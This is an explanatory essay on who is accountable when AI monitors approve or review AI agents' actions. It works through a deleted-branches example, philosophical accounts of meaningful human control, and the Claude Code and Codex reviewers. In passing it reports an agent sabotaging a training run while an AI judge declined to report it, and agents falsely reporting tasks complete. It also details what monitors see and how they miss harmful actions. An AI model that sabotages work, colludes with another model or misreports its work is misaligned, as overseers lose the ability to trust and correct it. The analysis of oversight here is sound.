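# Who is accountable when AI monitors oversee other AI systems

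## What AI monitors do and what accountability means

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Agents take more actions than people can read, so companies increasingly use AI monitors to check them. An AI monitor is a model that examines another model's actions, reasoning or output and can flag, block or report them. Monitors save people a lot of tedious work, but they also remove the person who used to review and approve each action, who was the most obvious person to ask when something went wrong.

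A programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" and leaves the desk. (Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, which a team usually keeps on a shared server.) The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them, though the programmer may have meant only the copies on one laptop. Before the command runs, a second model compares it with the request and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the approval system in the company's coding agent, gives this case as an example of what the second model should block.

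Suppose the second model lets the command through and several colleagues lose work. Such a mistake is quite possible. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but read too much permission into something the user had said. No human approved the deletion, but the programmer gave a vague instruction and a team leader switched on the automatic check. Their employer is the deployer, the organisation that put the model to use. The developer is the organisation that built both models and wrote the monitor's default rules. Any of these four might have to answer to the colleagues, and each can blame another.

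### Where the monitor sits and what people still see

If the programmer had to stay and approve every command, it would be clear who is accountable, but the agent would lose most of its usefulness. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem with an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviews each item, she is back to making every decision herself, but if she reviews only the general pattern, she may find out too late that something confidential went to the wrong person. Monitors provide oversight between these two extremes, at different points in an agent's lifecycle.

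An approval reviewer allows or refuses an action before it happens, in place of a person. Such reviewers are now an ordinary product feature, and one has been the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar feature in the Codex coding agent, describes the process. The agent works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it sends the reviewer a request with a shortened transcript of the session. The reviewer returns a decision and a written rationale. After a refusal, the agent must look for a safer route or stop and ask the user, who can also open a list of recent refusals and authorise a single retry. After an approval, the agent carries on, and the record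 goes into a saved transcript. The user is therefore told about refusals but has to search for wrongly approved actions, which can cause damage such as deleted branches.

Other monitors read transcripts afterwards. Some look only at commands and messages, while a chain-of-thought monitor also reads the reasoning that an agent writes as it works, which can reveal intentions that its actions don't show. Anthropic describes one such review of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The users had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10. The second score is relevant to the deleted branches because it distinguishes harm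 that users asked for from harm that agents caused on their own.

Reading whole sessions can also reveal patterns that no single approval shows. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes sequences in which every step looks reasonable while the agent's access slowly widens and its work becomes harder to reconstruct. In this kind of review, people see only the transcripts that the monitor flagged or a statistic computed from its grades, and they see them after the branches have gone.

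A model can also judge another model's work during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a second model, because people could not score so many attempts. People write the grader's instructions, read samples and watch the average scores. A grading error shifts the habits that the trained model later brings to every task, and the people in charge may not notice. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini, although its policy is to avoid this. The company found no clear loss in how well monitors could use those models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. A model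 rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write for appearance, which would give a chain-of-thought monitor less useful evidence.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight". Control consists of operational measures that act before or during an event to prevent failure. Oversight consists of governance and after-the-fact review, which detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. By these definitions, the approval reviewer and the training judge are forms of control, and the transcript reader is a form of oversight. A transcript reader can prevent harm only if someone connects it to a control, such as a way to halt the session.

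AI safety researchers use two related terms more narrowly. Scalable oversight covers methods that use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. For example, a model might point out suspicious lines in a very long program so that a programmer can judge them. AI control means designing safeguards to work even if the monitored model is acting against its operators. The agent in the branches example was merely too eager, and a safeguard that stops an overeager agent may still fail against one that is trying to get past it.

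### Weaker and stronger monitors

The monitor is often a less capable model than the agent. Such models are cheaper and faster, which matters because a monitor may have to run hundreds of times in a session and the agent waits for each decision. Anthropic built its reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model. The reviewer first gives each request a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Developers may also trust an older model more because they have watched it in use for longer. A less capable model is also less likely to be able to hide a plan of its own or collude with the agent.

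The argument for using the strongest model instead is that a monitor has to understand what it reads. A weak model may approve a harmful change to a program because it cannot follow the code. But the strongest model is often the same model as the agent, or one with very similar training, so the two may share a blind spot or a preference. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. Even if this does not happen often in practice, adding a second model does not guarantee an independent judgment.

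Whichever model a company chooses, somebody chose it, and that person can explain the choice in a way that the monitor cannot.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. People use the word for almost anything good about an institution, but this narrower definition makes it possible to check whether accountability is present.

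Some scholars dispute the last part of the definition and would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens replies that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Transparency is not enough for accountability for a related reason. Anyone on the programmer's team might be able to read in the transcript why the reviewer approved the deletion and ask questions about it, but nobody would be obliged to answer.

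Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that an accountability relation needs two things to work. The parties must roughly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standard, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. Both conditions are hard to meet in the case of the deleted branches. The programmer may think that the developer should explain, since the developer's monitor approved the command. The developer may think that the user should, since Anthropic states that its reviewer is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Even if everyone agrees that the team leader should explain, the leader can report only that the monitor was on and approved the command. A useful account would explain why the leader thought the monitor was good enough for a shared server. To give that account, the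 leader would need some knowledge of how often the monitor fails and a record of the information it had when it approved the command.

An actor can also be much more accountable to one forum than to another. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A monitor's supplier can easily end up in the same position, because it reports to its customer under a contract, while a stranger whose data the agent leaked has nobody to question.

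It also doesn't help to name someone who could not have acted. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. They divide human oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, designers watch performance over many cases and change the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. An approval reviewer takes over much of the real-time layer, so the people who can still change what happens are mostly in the other two. Those layers are therefore the place to look for someone who can give an account. The programmer who was away from the desk is a poor candidate unless the vague instruction was itself the fault.

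### Moral responsibility and liability

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what happened, and it does not require a forum. A programmer who knew that colleagues kept unfinished work on the server, and typed a careless instruction anyway, deserves some blame even if nobody asks about it. A team leader who tested the monitor thoroughly before switching it on may deserve no blame but still has to explain the loss to the head of the department. Lechterman attributes to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum the view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did without being responsible for it. Other philosophers treat responsibility as a precondition of accountability.

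Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Baum and colleagues describe a form of responsibility that does not depend on fault. They argue that whoever set the agent's rules is answerable for the outcome, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A company can be liable even if no individual in it did anything blameworthy, and it can meet that duty without explaining anything. An insurer may pay for the lost work and the parties sign a settlement, while the colleagues never learn why the check failed. DeBardeleben adds that liability gives an organisation reasons to take care, but deciding who pays after a failure does not stop the command beforehand. Liability has no effect until the damage is done unless the organisation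 responds to it with narrower permissions, checks and records.

### Why the monitor cannot answer for itself

The monitor meets several of Bovens's conditions, since it produces a justification, a person can question it further, and a forum can judge its replies. But it has no obligation to answer and faces no consequences. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders would dispute that it faces no consequences. Lechterman reports their view that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

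DeBardeleben regards such changes as engineering feedback. A human operator's decisions are affected by knowing that a bad one may cost a job or a professional reputation. A model has neither to lose, even if it can accurately predict the results of its actions. This seems the better view for present systems. If such changes counted as sanctions, so would replacing a faulty thermostat, and the word "sanction" would no longer have anything to do with deterrence. DeBardeleben allows that future systems might have lasting interests that penalties could affect, but doubts that building them would be wise, since a system with a stake in its own survival has a reason to hide its defects.

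A court cannot order a monitor to pay compensation, because the monitor owns nothing and is not a legal person. When things go wrong, people sue the company, as host A Martínez says in introducing Kaste's NPR report *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (2026). Some American legislatures want to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had passed laws against AI personhood by 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and other states have bills pending. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system and leave liability with the people or entities in control of it.

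The Regulatory Review objects that these laws set no date or procedure for reconsidering them. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* goes further, arguing that legal personhood could one day give agents an incentive to obey the law, and that without it victims may struggle to find anyone liable for what a highly autonomous system does. Both of its arguments are about agents that have their own goals and something to lose. If the programmer's colleagues have a claim, it is against a person or a company.

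## Testing whether human responsibility survives the delegation

The colleagues who lost their branches can complain to a person or a company, but that does not mean any person deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with some machines nobody does. People have traditionally held the manufacturer or the operator responsible for what a machine does because they control how it works, but they lack that control over learning machines. If neither can predict the machine's behaviour, even in principle, it is unfair to hold them responsible for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

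An AI monitor seems to widen the responsibility gap. The team leader who switched on the approval reviewer could not predict which commands the agent would attempt or which ones the reviewer would allow. The blame cannot pass to the software either, because, as *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) notes, a system that people programmed does not seem to be a moral agent.

### Whether the gap exists and whether it matters

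Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, they think either that there is no leftover responsibility to assign or that ordinary methods, such as tracing a fault back to an earlier decision, already assign it to someone. The philosopher Christian List instead compares AI systems to organisations, which can be responsible as groups.

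Ordinary methods of assigning responsibility can resolve many cases involving monitors. The team leader could not know that these particular branches would disappear, but could know that the reviewer would sometimes approve a bad command. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't predict the result either, but other people will still hold them to account for it because they knew they were using a coin. If a supplier had assured the leader that the reviewer never approved unrequested deletions, and the leader had no way to check, the leader would be much closer to the operator Matthias described. Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends partly on what people knew or could have found out, which an assessor can investigate.

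Other philosophers think the gap matters less than people suppose. Baum and colleagues adopt Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp's view that the real task is to close a "control gap" by building systems whose risks are acceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are even welcome. In a tragic choice every option has a serious moral cost, and handing the choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. A shared code server rarely presents anyone with a tragic choice. Closing the control gap also takes responsible people, because somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable and keep them at that level.

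Part of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the harm to the people it affected, or nobody who can account to the public for an official decision. The fourth gap opens before any harm occurs, when the people who build and use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Identifying who was to blame for the deleted branches would not close this fourth gap.

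### The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a test that covers prevention as well as blame. They were writing about autonomous weapons, for which many governments and campaigners had endorsed "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it meant. Putting a person in the process is not enough for such control, since that person's only task may be to press a button when a light comes on.

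They built on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked what kind of control over our actions makes us responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that a person needs a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own, but does not need a special power to escape cause and effect. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a neighbour in the street needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. They are excused because their way of deciding does not respond to a strong reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. To own a way of deciding, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects.

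Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements from a single mind to a combination of people and machines. The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their responsibility for it.

Tracking takes its name and its logic from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because it would show a different reading if the temperature were different. For the shared server, two statements would have to be true:

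- If the team had reason to keep a branch, the system would not delete it.
- If the team had reason to remove a branch and someone asked for that, the system would delete it.

A good past record does not establish either statement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A monitor could do well on familiar commands for an equally bad reason, for example because the dangerous ones usually contained certain words. Since many AI systems work with probabilities, they accept that designers will have to set a threshold for how reliable the response must be. The relation does not depend on anyone operating the controls. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts it with classic control theory in engineering, which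 concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine.

The clearest case of tracing is a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out beforehand whether it will let him do what he ought to do. He also has to trust engineers and inspectors, so responsibility may lie with them instead, and designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. Being away from the keyboard therefore does not excuse the team leader, who should have checked the reviewer before switching it on.

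The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, because the necessary understanding is split between the two groups. A monitor's developer and deployer could plausibly be in the same positions.

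This example is in some tension with the formal definition, which also counts a person who is merely "in the position to understand". The programmers surely could have realised that others might blame them. The looser wording suits an inquiry after the harm, because people shouldn't escape blame by avoiding knowledge. The stricter reading, which requires actual understanding, is better for approving a deployment, because a person who could have understood the monitor but doesn't will not prevent harm.

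### Four properties that engineers can design for

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two conditions into four practical properties. The researchers developed these through structured brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and AI-based hiring, so the properties are proposals rather than experimental findings.

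They start with a "moral operational design domain", an explicit statement of where the system can work and where it ought to. A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon but ought not to. The statement might allow the approval reviewer to judge commands on a programmer's own laptop but not deletions on a shared server. The people and the AI systems also need compatible understandings of the task and of each other's limits. If the programmer believes that the reviewer looks for unfinished work, when it only compares the command with the request, then neither of them checks for unfinished work.

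The third property is an ordering. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability to use it:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability depends on time, information and tools as well as skill. If a car sounds the alarm at the last second, the driver has little ability to avoid a crash, whatever authority the manual gives them.

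Finally, human decisions and the system's actions should be linked in both directions. People who make a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. An investigator should later be able to start from any outcome and easily find the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition, but they think nobody could inspect tracing without it. In their view, a system must have each of the four properties to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having all four doesn't guarantee it.

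### Applying the conditions to a person, a monitor and an agent

In the case of the deleted branches, the most important reason is the team's wish that nobody should lose unfinished work. The programmer's narrower reason is wanting a tidy list. Tracking is a property of the whole system, which consists of the agent, the reviewer, the server's permissions and the people who set them up.

An assessor can test this by keeping the request the same and changing one fact. Suppose one of the branches whose names fit the pattern contains a colleague's unfinished work. The agent may try to delete that branch anyway. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system has responded to the team's reason even though the agent did not. The same is true if both models fail but the agent's account has no permission to delete anything on the server. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about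 roads, where separate lanes can keep a car under control even if it could not deal safely with cyclists.

The assessor can then change the reason. The team has now agreed to delete everything older than a year, and the programmer says so in the request. This time the deletion should go ahead, and blocking it would be a false alarm, which counts against tracking just as a miss does. A reviewer that refuses every deletion would have saved the colleague's work, but it fails here because its behaviour does not vary with what the team wants.

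To test for tracing, an assessor considers each person involved. The programmer knows what the instruction meant but may not know how the reviewer interprets vague ones. The developer's engineers know that the reviewer tends to infer more permission than a user's words give, but they may consider a customer's server the customer's responsibility. The team leader chose to rely on the reviewer and probably expects to be questioned if something goes wrong. If the leader also knows about the reviewer's tendency and can restrict what the agent may do, the outcome traces to the leader. If not, the assessor has to keep looking, perhaps among the people who approve tools for the whole company.

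### Four ways the two conditions can combine

Suppose the leader tested the reviewer on a copy of the team's code, saw it approve deletions nobody had asked for, and removed the agent's permission to delete shared branches. The leader kept the reviewer for everything else, where it worked well, and told the team who would be accountable for the arrangement. This meets both conditions. A harmful command may still get through, but the leader will be able to explain what risk the team was running and why.

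Now suppose the reviewer works equally well but was switched on by default. The supplier publishes nothing about its errors and gives customers no way to test it, while the supplier's engineers assume that customers take responsibility for its use. This arrangement meets only the tracking condition. It can run for years without trouble, and its good record will discourage people from asking who understands the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still deny that the reviewer is under meaningful human control, however well it responds to reasons. They compare such a system to a manipulated person, who acts for reasons that are not their own.

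The reverse happens when a leader switches on the reviewer before a deadline, hoping nothing will happen, despite knowing that it cannot tell abandoned branches from active ones and that colleagues will rightly be angry if it goes wrong. The leader doesn't want anyone's work deleted, but the system does not respond to that wish. Only tracing is met, so there is somebody to blame, but the colleagues have still lost their work. A company is in the same position if it names a knowledgeable person on a form and does nothing about the monitor's performance.

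The result would be different for a leader who wanted the colleagues' work gone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war meets both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Meeting the conditions makes people responsible for what a system does, even when what it does is wrong.

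If neither condition is met, the reviewer approves harmful commands and nobody with any power over it understands that it might. This case comes closest to the gap Matthias described. It is probably rarer than it looks, because an inquiry will often find someone who could have run a simple test. If the supplier made testing impossible, the inquiry should turn to the supplier and whoever bought a safeguard they could not check.

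### How a better monitor can weaken tracing

Suppose an agent attempts a thousand commands in a week, ten of which would do harm. A programmer who has to approve each one gets tired and stops only six of the harmful ones. A good AI reviewer stops nine, which improves tracking and leaves the team better off. But the programmer saw each of the four harmful commands he let through and can give a reason, however weak, why it looked safe. No person saw the one that the AI reviewer let through or made the decision to allow it, so no person understands that decision.

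Other effects take longer to appear. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a driver with final authority over an automated car may lose awareness of the road and eventually, through lack of practice, the skill to intervene. Similarly, a team leader who sees one failure a month will learn little about how the reviewer fails, and a better reviewer would give them even fewer chances to learn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite work suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences. This undermines the other requirement of tracing, that people recognize their own responsibility.

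Reading the reviewer's written rationale later may not be enough for a person to understand its decision. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives two reasons for doubt. A model's account of its reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how it reached the answer, and even an accurate account may leave out what the reader needs. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana over a pear "because of the creaminess of the banana". Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but it doesn't explain the choice, because the pear's sweetness was a reason to choose the pear. Similarly, a reviewer that writes "the user asked for a clean-up" hasn't explained why the request outweighed the danger to other people's work.

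Sometimes no such explanation exists. Kozlovski uses the term "reasons underdetermination" for choices in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good, such as the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A monitor still has to return a decision in such a case. Designers could have the monitor pass these cases to a person, but if they are common, it will save much less work.

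### Objections to the two conditions

Critics have asked whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be relevant and belong to humans, which doesn't settle whose reasons prevail when people disagree, as when the programmer wants the branches deleted and the colleagues want them kept. Veluwenkamp answers that a system should respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates its user. Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambler who tells a self-driving car to take him to the casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but few people would want the car to refuse. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ranking reasons by their distance from the action, so that the system follows an immediate wish only if it does not conflict with a broader commitment. Under that rule, the team's policy on shared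 work overrides the programmer's request.

Kozlovski objects that such a ranking assumes a common scale for measuring reasons, which may not exist. An officer responding to a mutiny cannot calculate how much justice to trade for reconciliation. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to automate the whole judgment, but it is a weaker objection to the test, because somebody has to decide which reasons take priority on a shared server. If nobody at the deployer has done so, the company has adopted the developer's default rules without examining them, and an assessor can find that out.

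A second worry is that tracing is too easy, because a large organisation can always point to an executive who signed something. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep sufficient control over autonomous weapons if they follow existing NATO targeting procedures before deploying them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised from a distance, but deny that a procedure guarantees it. They quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Ordering someone to assess all this does not make them able to do it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who merely signs off on an AI system's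 hiring recommendations. The manager has authority but not the ability to use it, and blaming such a person would create what researchers call a moral crumple zone.

A distant manager can satisfy the tracing condition, but only if they know how the monitor fails in that organisation's work and can act on those failures. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method from automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. This is more informative than a yes-or-no judgement about one executive, and it gives proper weight to designers and regulators, who can change a system without operating it.

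Kozlovski notes that the framework is also deliberately vague about how much that person has to understand, so that designers can adapt it, and discusses a case from an earlier paper by Baum, Mantel and others. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant named April on the advice of an accredited hiring system. He doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. Baum, Mantel and others conclude that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination, because he could not know that he was discriminating. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot explain the decision either, and only passes on the system's verdict. This suggests that a person who trusts a system in general still needs to know its reasons in the particular case.

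But Herbert also lacked a general understanding of how the system treats applicants. Someone who submitted pairs of applications differing only in the applicant's race and sex could have discovered the bias without learning why April was turned down. Herbert had only an accreditation. A team leader who has measured the reviewer's mistakes on commands like the team's own knows much more than that, and can tell a colleague why the risk seemed worth taking. This may well be enough when the harm is a lost day's work, but it would not be enough for April, because the decision was a judgment about her and she can fairly ask what it was based on.

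### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues deal with agents whose decisions even a conscientious person could not understand one by one. The agent that handles the research leader's correspondence declines meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as short notice or a full slot. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students who wanted supervision. The research leader would never have agreed to that, but an approval reviewer that judged each refusal separately would have allowed them all.

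They propose exercising oversight before the agent acts. The principal, the person on whose behalf the agent works, writes a "normative agenda" with four parts. For the shared server, these might be the purpose (a shorter list of branches), the limits of the agent's authority (local copies only), the considerations for cases the rules don't cover (unfinished work matters more than tidiness) and the conditions for calling a person (any branch that someone else has edited recently). The principal then inspects what the agent did over many actions and revises the agenda. Inspection often reveals a commitment she had never thought to write down, as the pattern of refusals does with the students. Monitors are one way to enforce the agenda and call her back when its conditions are met.

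This offers a way to trace responsibility even when a good monitor has made that harder. No one needs to have understood the approval of a particular command, as long as someone wrote the standard it should have met and kept checking the results against it. That person is answerable, meaning that the people whose interests the agenda should have protected can demand reasons from her. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify what happened nor show that the agenda was at fault in a way she could not reasonably have known about.

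The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, reply that the principal's earlier chance to take precautions gave her enough opportunity, even if her precautions were faultless. If a sound agenda fails because the software did not carry it out, the provider must answer. Principal and provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so Baum and colleagues expect a surplus of responsible parties where Matthias saw no one responsible.

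This is a convincing reply to the claim that nobody owes an explanation, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can give one, which was Lechterman's second requirement for accountability. Baum and colleagues argue that a student still has a right to an answer even if the principal cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed. That is true, but the student may get an apology and little information.

The account has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Agendas and inspections can become formalities that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. Both require sustained attention, which a principal without support will not have. The analysis assumes a single human principal and leaves out institutions, groups who share oversight, and agents that negotiate with each other. The case of the deleted branches already fits this assumption poorly, because the programmer, the team leader and their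 employer share the principal's role. The argument is philosophical and leaves open how people write agendas in practice and how well inspection works at large volumes.

The scheme works only if people can express reasons in the agenda, compare the agent's conduct with it and make revisions that take effect. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents allow this, and cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. They argue that the deployer should wait if a high-risk deployment needs anticipatory oversight but cannot support it.

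### Questions for an assessor

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) suggests a table that records what the system does, which human roles oversee it, where responsibility might go missing and what requirement would prevent that. Experts rated requirements written with this method higher on average than those written with a standard method on six of seven measures, although most participants were students and the researchers have not tried it on real industrial projects. The following questions would help fill in such a table.

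- Whose interests should the monitor protect, and who decided that? If staff can name only the user, they have probably never discussed the other people whom the agent affects.
- What happens if one relevant fact changes and everything else stays the same? Ask to see the trial, including one in which the action should go ahead. An overall accuracy figure does not answer this question.
- Who can describe how the monitor fails and also expects to answer for it? Put this to the developer and the deployer separately. If each names the other, nobody satisfies the tracing condition.
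- What could that person have changed last month, and with what information? A manager who has never altered a setting or rejected a recommendation may not be able to.
- Which human decisions led to this approval? Choose a real one from the record. There is a problem if the explanation stops at "the model allowed it".
- When did an inspection last lead to a change in the written rules? If it never has, either the rules were perfect from the start or nobody is really inspecting.
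- What would a person harmed by the agent learn, and from whom? Ask the named person to give that explanation aloud, for a case in which the monitor was wrong.

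## Deciding what an AI monitor may approve without a person

An assessor who asks these questions will often arrive at an early decision about which actions the approval reviewer may allow by itself and which must wait for a person. Two such reviewers, OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex and Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code, show what that decision involves and how easily a team can leave it to the vendor.

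### From request to decision

Most of what an agent does never reaches a reviewer. Codex's sandbox, for example, lets the agent read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the customer has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular commands. It then lets through read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. The command to delete branches on a shared server would need review in either product, unless someone had already written a rule allowing it.

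The two reviewers work from different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their output. It can also look things up, though it rarely does, and it never receives the agent's hidden reasoning. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by the OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), it weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

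Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic withheld the explanations so the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It withheld the output mainly to protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to hijack the agent. When Anthropic tried a reviewer that received everything, it did worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. A reviewer that received only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

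This choice limits which facts the system can respond to. Suppose the agent lists the branches and the output shows that a colleague edited one of them yesterday. Codex's reviewer may receive that output. Anthropic's does not, so it could not act on the colleague's edit however capable the model was. Anthropic has since added an exception for commands that would discard work the user has not yet committed to the project's history. Claude Code now checks for such work and gives the reviewer the result. This helps protect the user's own files, but not a colleague's branch on the server. An assessor who changes one fact to see whether the decision changes should first check that the reviewer would receive that fact.

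### What happens after a refusal

When Codex's reviewer refuses a request, the agent is also told not to pursue the same result by a workaround. If the user authorises a retry, the reviewer checks the request again and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users overrule the refusal. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

In auto mode, Claude Code falls back to manual approval after the monitor refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and customers can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once a person approves the pending action. When Anthropic first described the system, an unattended session that reached either limit ended. According to Anthropic's documentation, by late November 2026, if a session had no way to prompt anyone, the agent kept working but the refused action still did not run. A company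 that leaves agents running overnight therefore can't count on the fallback to bring in a person.

When Codex refuses a command, it returns a written rationale, while in most Claude Code sessions the agent gets only the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". A team leader reading that label later will know which rule applied but not how the reviewer interpreted the command.

### What happens to ten thousand actions

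Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests. The proportions will vary with the work and the sandbox's settings.

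The reviewer saves the user a great deal of work, but the user now hears about only three actions in ten thousand. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If all seven refusals were correct, and the reviewer catches about nine harmful requests in ten, then it approved roughly one harmful action, which nobody would find by looking at the three cases sent back to the user.

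The sandbox decided far more cases than the reviewer did, so whoever set its limits bears more responsibility than one would infer from the reviewer's figures alone. People also loosen those limits for convenience. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, but narrower rules still apply and can let a destructive command run without review. OpenAI advises customers who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox for safe, routine work rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

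### How often the reviewers miss something

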